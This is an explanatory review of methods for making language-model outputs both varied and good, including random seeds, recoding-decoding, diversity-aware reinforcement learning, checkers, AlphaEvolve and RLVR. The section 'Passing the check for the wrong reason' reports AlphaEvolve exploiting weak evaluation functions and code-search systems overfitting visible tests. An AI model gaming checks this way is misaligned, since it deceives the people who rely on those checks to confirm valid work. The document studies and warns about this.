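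Asking for a long list of answers can lower their quality. Liu and colleagues collected 50 answers per request from 18 open models and graded them from 1 to 10 with a reward model. For a model chosen at random for each request, single-answer prompts gave 13.7 distinct answers with an average quality of 4.9, while prompts for a full list gave 27.8 with an average of 3.7. On another set of requests, answers from full lists were about a third as long as those from single-answer prompts. Quality also fell and became more uneven as a list went on, so a user who picks a late entry gets a worse answer on average and has less idea how good it will be. Total coverage still nearly doubled, from 9.9% to 18.1%, so a full list is useful to someone who will read all of it, but a single-answer prompt is better for someone who needs one good answer.

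A user could ask for a list of short ideas and then have the model write each one up separately. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) also uses instructions to get variety. It reports up to 2.4 times the diversity of earlier methods on the Vendi score, at similar or higher quality, in tasks ranging from chat to protein design. The gains persisted under greedy decoding, so varied answers don't require token-level randomness.

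### Random strings before the answer

The ideas on a list still come from the model, which may write nearly the same list every time. Another approach adds randomness from outside the model, as input that has no meaning. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Roll the dice and look before you leap*, using small invented tasks where a program can check every output.

In one of these tasks, called sibling discovery, a hidden family tree connects parents with their children. Each training example names two children of the same parent and then the parent. The model has to produce new examples that are correct but not in its training data. The parent comes last in the text, but the model has to choose one before writing the first child, or the two children may not be siblings. Finding a pun is similar, since the writer needs two words with a hidden link.

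With *seed-conditioning*, the researchers put a random string, unrelated to the example, in front of each training example. After training, they give the model new random strings and use greedy decoding, so the string is the only source of variation. They score the share of outputs that are correct, different from one another and absent from the training data. Seed-conditioning scored about as well as temperature sampling, and better in some conditions.

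It is not settled why a meaningless string helps. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that it lets the model work out one plan at a time. With ordinary sampling, the model has to compute probabilities for the first child that combine all possible parents, and the random draw then commits it to one parent. With a seed, it can commit to a parent before it writes anything. The test score combines validity with novelty and variety, so incorrect outputs lower it. The tasks are tiny compared with writing a story, and a model needs training with seeds before it can use them this way.

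In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2026) use random strings without training. They prompt the model to write a random string first and then calculate its choice from that string. For example, a model choosing among five plots might write "qmtb", add up the letters' positions in the alphabet (17 + 13 + 20 + 2 = 52) and divide by 5. The remainder is 2, so it writes the second plot. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) classifies both this and verbalized sampling as prompting methods, and describes the strings as sources of entropy.

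Chat models are bad at choosing random numbers, and their random strings are biased too, but combining many characters removes most of the bias. Suppose a model writes ten digits that are each odd 80% of the time, independently of one another. The chance that their sum is even is

(1 + (1 − 2 × 0.8)¹⁰) / 2 ≈ 0.503

So even if each digit has an 80/20 bias, the resulting coin flip is almost fair. Real strings work less well, because their characters depend on one another and a model may produce the same string repeatedly. The model must also sample the string at a temperature above zero, since greedy decoding would produce the same string every time.

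Misaki and Akiba report that the method brings the frequencies of a model's answers close to the requested probabilities and makes answers to NoveltyBench's open-ended requests more varied. Matching the requested frequencies is a form of reliability when the user wants a fair draw, but it doesn't show whether the chosen plot is good or whether the facts in an answer are true.

### Random nouns and word beginnings

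A random string can select among ideas the model is already likely to produce. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* (Luo, King and colleagues, 2026) uses random words to push the model toward ideas it would otherwise almost never produce. The method is meant for someone who is looking for a research topic or a wedding dress, for example, and wants to see hundreds of possibilities before choosing.

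The *recoding-decoding* method puts a phrase such as "Related to FOOD" before the request, choosing the noun at random from a list of 2,000. It also starts each sentence of the answer with the first three letters of a random common word, and the model completes the sentence with its normal settings. If the request is for a topic in world history, FOOD and "Pas" might lead to "Pasta and the silk road", and SKY and "Tib" to "Tibetan sky burials". A final step corrects the grammar.

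Luo and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 for five interesting battlefields 1,000 times with each method. The model named only 19 different battlefields with ordinary sampling, all in Europe and America, and 1,307 from around the world with recoding-decoding. Using a second model that could search the web to check the answers, they rejected none of the 5,000 from ordinary sampling and 113 of the 5,000 from recoding-decoding, so relevance fell from 100% to about 98%.

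They also compared several methods on 50 brainstorming topics. A judge model scored how much pairs of answers differed and whether each answer was relevant, with a maximum score of 1 for each measure. The GPT-3.5 results allow a direct comparison with temperature.

| Method | Diversity | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0.641 | 0.997 |
| Temperature 1.6, with corrected grammar | 0.805 | 0.920 |
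| Varied phrases such as "Think outside the box" | 0.812 | 0.865 |
| Earlier ideas kept in the prompt | 0.908 | 0.981 |
| Recoding-decoding | 0.943 | 0.997 |

Raising the temperature made about 8% of the answers irrelevant, while recoding-decoding gave more variety without reducing relevance. This is the clearest evidence here for varying the idea instead of every word. But recoding-decoding's effect on relevance depends on the model and the request. With DeepSeek-3, relevance on the same topics fell from 0.993 to 0.945. On open-ended questions from a history forum, the share of GPT-5.1's answers that were irrelevant rose from about 1 in 700 to 1 in 20.

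Relevance is also an easy standard. The researchers counted answers the judge called "partially relevant" as fully relevant, because people considered 77% of them fully relevant. But a relevant dress design can be ugly, and a relevant answer about history can be false. The method has no step for correcting facts, because Luo and colleagues found that such a step tends to turn unusual answers back into conventional ones. The omission matters little for a list of book topics, but it leaves accuracy untested where the model writes about less familiar things.

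Luo and colleagues deliberately did not score quality, arguing that reward models score mainstream answers higher. In their example, a reward model rated "The Enlightenment in Europe" 10 out of 10 as a book topic and Tibetan sky burial 2 out of 10. The same objection applies to the comparison of long lists, because Liu and colleagues used a reward model from the same series. Some of the decline they found toward the end of a list may reflect unfamiliar answers rather than bad ones. Having people rate usefulness would be a better test than leaving quality out, though it would cost more and the ratings could also favor familiar answers.

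Most of the tests used short lists in which every line is a separate idea. Giving each sentence a new random beginning suits that format, but in a story it could keep changing the direction of the plot. On 100 requests from NoveltyBench with five answers each, all five answers were distinct for 95% of the requests with recoding-decoding, 85% with verbalized sampling, 82% for people and 15% with ordinary sampling. Verbalized sampling is therefore about as varied as a group of people for a handful of answers, and recoding-decoding is mainly useful for someone who wants hundreds.

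### Rewarding variety and quality together

Springer and colleagues tried several prompts to increase variety, without changing the models' weights, on Qwen and Llama chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. One kind of prompt had the model think up ideas and then write a story from one of them. Another had it write several stories in the same context and told it to vary them. With both kinds, the stories were still less varied than the base models' stories, so some of the loss of variety may have to be prevented during training.

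*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DARLING, a method that changes the reward used in reinforcement learning. During training, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a trained classifier groups them by meaning so that a reworded answer doesn't count as new. Each answer's reward is its quality score multiplied by a diversity score, which depends on how many of the other answers differ from it in meaning.

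Suppose a model writes eight metaphors for time. Six compare it to a river and have a quality of 0.9 each, one is original with a quality of 0.8, and one is nonsense with a quality of 0.2. If a metaphor's diversity is the share of the other seven that differ from it, each river metaphor scores 2/7, or about 0.29, and the other two score 1.

| Answer | Quality | Diversity | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
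| River | 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 1.19 |
| Original metaphor | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| Nonsense | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.20 |

Adding the scores would give nonsense a slightly higher total than a good but common answer, while multiplying them puts nonsense last. Multiplying offers only limited protection, because a strange answer with a quality of 0.3 would still score higher than the rivers. This problem shrinks as the model's answers become more varied. When all eight differ, every diversity score is 1, so only quality affects the ranking.

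Li and colleagues compared DARLING with reinforcement learning that rewarded quality alone. On instruction following and creative writing, models trained with DARLING gave better and more novel answers. On competition math, they solved more problems, both on the first attempt and at least once in many attempts. First-attempt accuracy measures reliability here because a program can check the final answer. The writing results are again averages of quality, so they don't show how bad the worst outputs were. The researchers think the reward for variety helped because it made the model try more approaches during training, some of which were better.

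*Forty Shades of Blue* also uses reinforcement learning, but links the variety to explicit *mode tokens*, special inputs that tell the model which kind of answer to give. The labels that Springer and colleagues added to pretraining documents serve a similar purpose, but the model chooses them itself before it writes the text. If z stands for the labels and y for the text, the probability of a text is

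P(y) = Σ R(z) × Q(y | z)

where R is how often the model chooses each set of labels and Q is how it writes once it has chosen. Ordinary fine-tuning changes both, so a narrow set of example answers also narrows the choice of subjects. *Annotation-anchored training*, as the researchers call their method, aims to change only Q, which is why it fine-tunes the model on the answers and not on the labels.

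This works only if the model learns the labels during pretraining. The table shows the variety of stories from models with 2.5 billion parameters, measured as the average entropy of eight features.

| Model | Entropy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 8.56 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 6.88 |
| Annotation-anchored training | 8.30 |
| The same, but without writing labels before the story | 7.01 |

Almost all the gain disappears when the model doesn't write the labels first, even though its training was the same. In another test, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned models on stories with 5, 14 or 48 topics. The number of topics strongly affected how varied the ordinary model's stories were, but had much less effect on the annotation-anchored model's stories.

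The researchers also used a judge model to measure quality at temperatures from 0.6 to 1.1. At equal quality, the annotation-anchored model's stories were much more varied than the ordinary model's. Raising the ordinary model's temperature lowered quality and, beyond some point, stopped adding variety. As in the other studies of writing, the quality scores are averages from a judge. One printed example, in which "the geographical context" changes and cities "grew strange", suggests that some of the varied stories are hard to follow, though models this small often write that way.

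The largest annotation-anchored model did slightly worse than the ordinarily fine-tuned model on seven of nine knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. Their averages over all nine were close, 62.3% and 62.4%, because the annotation-anchored model did much better on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, with 65.5% against 57.2%. Over the other eight, it averaged about 1.2 points lower. It got 36.4% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K right, compared with 35.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. The labels replaced some ordinary text in pretraining, which may explain a small loss. If so, the model lost a little knowledge in exchange for variety, but far less than it would lose in coherence if the same variety came from a higher temperature.

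## Generating many candidates and keeping those that pass a check

Sampling rules, prompts and training are all meant to make a model's outputs both varied and good. Another approach is to let the model produce many bad outputs and use a *checker* to reject them before anyone relies on them. A checker can be anything that accepts or rejects a finished output, such as a test suite, a proof checker, an experiment or a judge model. Checkers don't depend on how the model ranked its tokens, so the limits on rank-based cutoffs don't apply to them.

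### What a checker changes

Suppose a cautious setting gives a new and good output once in 1,000 draws, and a bold setting once in 100. If each draw succeeds with probability P, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K draws is

1 − (1 − P)^K

Over 100 draws, this probability is about 10% for the cautious setting and 63% for the bold one. If the checker makes no mistakes, everything it accepts is good with either setting, and the bold setting's extra failures only use computing time. The user can therefore choose the setting that most often gives something new and good, even if most of its outputs are bad. That isn't always the highest temperature, because rare valid tokens can become less likely again at very high temperatures.

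Real checkers make mistakes. Let b be the share of draws that are bad and f the share of bad outputs that the checker passes. If it passes every good output, the share of accepted outputs that are bad is

b × f / (b × f + 1 − b)

Suppose the checker passes every good output and 5% of bad ones. If 90% of the bold setting's outputs are bad, about 31% of those the checker accepts are bad. If 10% of the cautious setting's outputs are bad, about 0.6% of those accepted are bad. To match that, the bold setting would need a checker that passes only 1 in 1,600 bad outputs instead of 1 in 20.

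The cautious setting's figure is so low mainly because most of its outputs are good but familiar, and a user looking for something new would ignore those. If every bad output that passes looks new, 1,000 cautious draws give 5 false discoveries and 1 real one, while 1,000 bold draws give 45 false and 10 real. More than 80% of the apparent discoveries are false at both settings, so reliability for this user depends almost entirely on the checker.

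Adding a second checker with the same error rate would reduce the bold setting's 31% to about 2% if the two checkers' mistakes were independent, but it wouldn't help if both missed the same errors.

### FunSearch

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, combined a language model with an automatic checker in a system called FunSearch. One of their problems was to find large *cap sets*. A cap set is a set of points on a grid where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2, and no three of the points lie on a line. (A line that leaves the grid on one side continues on the opposite side.)

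In FunSearch, the model wrote a short function that gives each point a priority, and a fixed program added points in that order, skipping any that would complete a line. Even a poor function therefore produced a valid cap set, though a small one. FunSearch discarded functions that failed to run within its time and memory limits, scored the rest, and put some of the best into the next prompt for the model to improve. The published results took about a million samples and include a cap set of 512 points, the largest then known in eight dimensions.

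### How AlphaEvolve proposes, scores and reuses programs

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch. AlphaEvolve can change files of several hundred lines, where FunSearch changed a function of 10 to 20, and it needs thousands of samples instead of millions. The user supplies a working program, however crude, and an evaluation function that runs a program and returns one or more scores. The system then repeats these steps:

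1. It picks a program to improve from its database, along with several others as inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and any advice from the user. Parts of the wording can vary at random, to make the proposals more varied.
3. A language model proposes edits, each consisting of a passage to find and its replacement. In the 2025 version, Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied many quick proposals and Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied fewer but better ones.
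4. The system applies the edits and tests the new program, starting with easy tests and moving on to harder ones only if the results are promising.
5. It stores promising programs with their scores, so that later prompts can use them.

The database has to keep more than the best programs, or every prompt would soon contain variations on one idea. *RankEvolve* (2026) describes a similar system that sorts programs into a grid by their length and by how much they differ from the others. A new program enters a cell if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the program already there. An unusual program with a mediocre score can therefore survive as long as no better program lands in its cell. The system also runs several of these grids, called islands, and occasionally copies top programs between them. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) reports that replacing such a database with a simple ranking by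 score made the search noticeably weaker.

The formula for independent draws doesn't describe AlphaEvolve exactly, because each stored program changes later prompts and therefore the chance of success. When Novikov and colleagues removed this reuse by giving the model the same starting program every time, the system did worse on both problems they used for the comparison.

### What AlphaEvolve found

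On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. Novikov and colleagues also used it to find ways to multiply matrices with fewer scalar multiplications. The table gives some of the results.

| Problem | Best before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplications for two 4 × 4 matrices | 49 | 48 |
| Multiplications for a 3 × 4 and a 4 × 7 matrix | 66 | 63 |
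| Multiplications for two 5 × 5 matrices | 93 | 93 |
| Spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 |

The 4 × 4 result works for complex numbers and improves on a method from 1969. The program that AlphaEvolve wrote for this search also combines random exploration with a strict check. It adds random noise that fades to zero over the run, and a setting called "hallucination" replaces some values at random. This randomness can't make the final result wrong, because the evaluation function rounds every entry to a whole or half number before testing whether the method works.

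Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own systems, where it found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. The rule only ranks machines that the existing software has already found suitable, so a bad rule would waste capacity but couldn't send a job to a machine unable to run it. As with cap sets, part of the reliability comes from limiting what the model can change.

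In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and compared cheap and expensive language models. On one of the easier problems, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls, but its price was about 15 times lower for input and 30 times lower for output, so it was 7 to 15 times cheaper overall if the calls were equally long. On a harder problem, the cheap model couldn't find the most elaborate constructions. Runs that occasionally used cheap models sometimes did better than runs that used only expensive ones. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that a weaker model's ideas are usually worse but add variety, which is useful only because the evaluation function removes the bad ones.

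Similar results are possible without Google's models. According to *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open system with the same basic design matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems.

### How many proposals lead nowhere

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examines failed proposals in four open systems similar to AlphaEvolve. It covers 121 recorded runs of 100 steps each on math problems and programming contests, which contain 10,672 different programs. One system, GEPA, rejected 1,708 of its 2,137 programs, or 80%. The other three have no recorded rejections, so the 80% reflects GEPA's rule for keeping programs as well as the quality of the proposals.

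All four systems can be compared by the number of edits between the starting program and the final best one. The median was six for math problems and four for contests, so most of each run went into branches that contributed nothing to the best program. Many programs on those branches worked but led to nothing better. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the same lineage.

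The researchers also took 36 programs that had set a new best score and sent the prompt that produced each one to a model ten more times. The new programs almost always ran, but they were rarely identical to the original. They reached a median of 76% of the original's score, so setting a record depends partly on chance.

A high score doesn't prove that a program contains a new idea, because a checker that measures only the score can't distinguish a new algorithm from a well-chosen constant. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs on math problems and tuned only their numerical settings with a standard method, using 24 evaluations each. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the best score of the entire run.

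### The polynomial Hirsch conjecture

If a check is strict enough, it doesn't matter where a result came from. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture is about *polytopes*, which are flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions, such as a cube. According to the conjecture, you can get from any corner of a polytope to any other by following its edges, and the number of steps needed is at most some fixed polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, the mathematician Gil Kalai (2026) recalls leading an online collaboration in 2010 that tried to settle the question.

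In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts accepts the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture without having looked at it, because the proof checker Lean has certified it. Testing the claim on an actual polytope would be hopeless, since the smallest one in the construction has 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions, according to an AI model that Huiberts asked.

Lean verifies every step, so a wrong proof fails no matter who or what wrote it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture, but that is much easier than checking the argument. Faisal (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much computing the work took, what task it gave the model or how much people steered it. These facts would help us judge what the model can do on its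 own, but the theorem is equally reliable whether it took one attempt or a million.

Not all the other papers in OpenAI's public collection have this protection. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the papers available in early October, marks those that have Lean proofs and quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." Although all the papers came from an unreleased OpenAI model, a reader has reason to trust the ones with Lean proofs more.

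### Training a model on the check

Developers also use checkers during training. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This should make the model right more often on the first try, but a correct answer gets the same reward whether it is new or the model has given it many times.

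Training a model on its own checked attempts can favor one correct solution over another. Suppose the model gives correct solution A 40% of the time, correct solution B 10% of the time and wrong answers 50% of the time. The simplest training rule raises the logit of each correct solution in proportion to how often it appears. After one step of size 1, the probabilities are 49.7% for A, 10.7% for B and 39.6% for wrong answers. Accuracy has risen from 50% to about 60%, but A has gone from 4 times as likely as B to 4.6 times. The next step widens the gap further. Training also can't reward solutions that are missing from the attempts, and rare ones often are. With 16 attempts per problem, a solution with a probability of 1% has an 85% chance of never appearing.

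d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built a benchmark, ModeBench, to measure this narrowing. Its problems have several correct solutions, and the checker reports which one the model found as well as whether it is correct. One type of problem asks for a coloring of a network in which no two neighbors share a color. The main measure is the chance that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions:

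diversity = 1 − Σ q²

where q is each solution's share of the correct answers. This is one minus the collision probability, calculated among correct answers only, so a model can't raise its diversity by making mistakes.

Training Qwen2.5-3B with three versions of RLVR on five types of problem reduced diversity in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of the 128 Python test problems in more than one way. Afterward, it did so for as few as 22, depending on the version.

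Frontier models are very reliable on these problems but also very repetitive. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 coloring problems eight times each, and all 1,024 answers were correct, but they included an average of only 1.16 different colorings per problem. More attempts hardly helped. On Python problems with several hundred possible solutions, 512 attempts produced only one to four different solutions. The tests used only the released models, so the results don't show how much of the repetition comes from RLVR. Combining answers from two different models covered more solutions than either model alone.

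To reduce the narrowing, d'Aliberti and colleagues store one example of each correct solution the model finds and keep training on all of them equally. Unlike methods that reward quality and diversity together, this leaves the reward unchanged. It can only preserve solutions the model has already found. In the smallest model they trained, with half a billion parameters, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts was 90% higher than with ordinary RLVR, and the effective number of correct solutions was 1.9 times as high. The extra solutions also helped when the researchers changed a problem, for example by removing one of the colors, because the model was more likely to have another answer that was still valid.

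### First tries and many tries

In 2025, a related debate began over whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it solve familiar ones more consistently. d'Aliberti and colleagues cite Yue and colleagues, among others, for evidence that such training can reduce the number of problems a model solves when given many attempts.

Both effects can occur at once. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems in 10% of its attempts, while the trained model always solves 60 of them and never solves the other 40. On the first try, the trained model solves 60 problems and the base model about 10. With nine tries per problem, they solve about the same number. With 50 tries, the base model solves more than 99 and the trained model still solves 60.

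However, counting a problem as solved when any of many tries succeeds can make the base model look better than it is. If the checker tests only the final answer, random guessing on a four-option question succeeds at least once in ten tries 94% of the time. A fair test needs problems whose answers are hard to guess or a checker that also covers the reasoning.

Training a model to pass a check doesn't have to worsen its results over many attempts. DARLING's reward for variety and the stored solutions in ModeBench both improved those results, which suggests that how much training narrows a model's outputs depends at least partly on the training method.

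### Passing the check for the wrong reason

Drawing more candidates also makes it more likely that a weak checker will pass a bad one. In the earlier example, 100 bold draws contain about 90 bad outputs. If each of these has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 99%, which is higher than the 63% chance of finding something new and good.

A system that learns from the check makes this worse, because it builds on whatever passes. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit faults in their evaluation functions, which they call a "cheating phenomenon". Some of these functions had to confirm that a quantity was positive everywhere but tested it only at selected points, so a construction could pass without being positive between them. Others used unreliable answers from cheap language models. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up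 a problem, but the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) who used AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions.

Even a valid test can be too narrow. Pelleriti and colleagues took the contest programs that scored best on visible tests and rescored them on hidden tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning that their visible scores improved while their hidden scores got worse. On one problem, a system's visible score improved while its contest rating on the hidden tests fell by 1,610 points. Another system's rating rose by 1,606 points on the same problem.

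### When the only check is a judgment

No program can determine whether a story, research idea or piece of advice is good. A judge model can score them, but GPT-4o's grades agreed only moderately with people's, and another judge model favored scrambled stories when judging creativity. AlphaEvolve can use a language model to grade qualities such as a program's simplicity, but these grades are an optional addition to the evaluation function.

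When a judge picks the best of many candidates, the winner's score also tends to be too high, even if the judge has no bias. Suppose 100 research ideas vary in true quality with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's errors have the same spread. On average, the top-scoring idea will be rated about 3.5 above the mean but will really be only 1.8 above it, while a perfect judge would pick one 2.5 above it. The chosen idea is still much better than average, but it will tend to look worse once someone carries it out. Judges probably make larger errors on unfamiliar ideas, and if so, many of the top-rated ideas will be unusual ones with inflated scores.

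Experiments are a better check on research ideas, but they are too slow and expensive for a system to run thousands of them to find one success. Novikov and colleagues therefore exclude tasks that require manual experiments, since AlphaEvolve needs automatic scores. They contrast AlphaEvolve with AI Co-Scientist, which writes both its hypotheses and the criteria for judging them in ordinary language. This approach covers far more of science but lacks the protection against hallucination that comes from running a program.

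Fiction can at least be tested on readers, although they disagree and may prefer a familiar story to an original one. Advice is harder to check, because someone who takes a job on a model's recommendation finds out only later how it went and never learns how the alternatives would have turned out.
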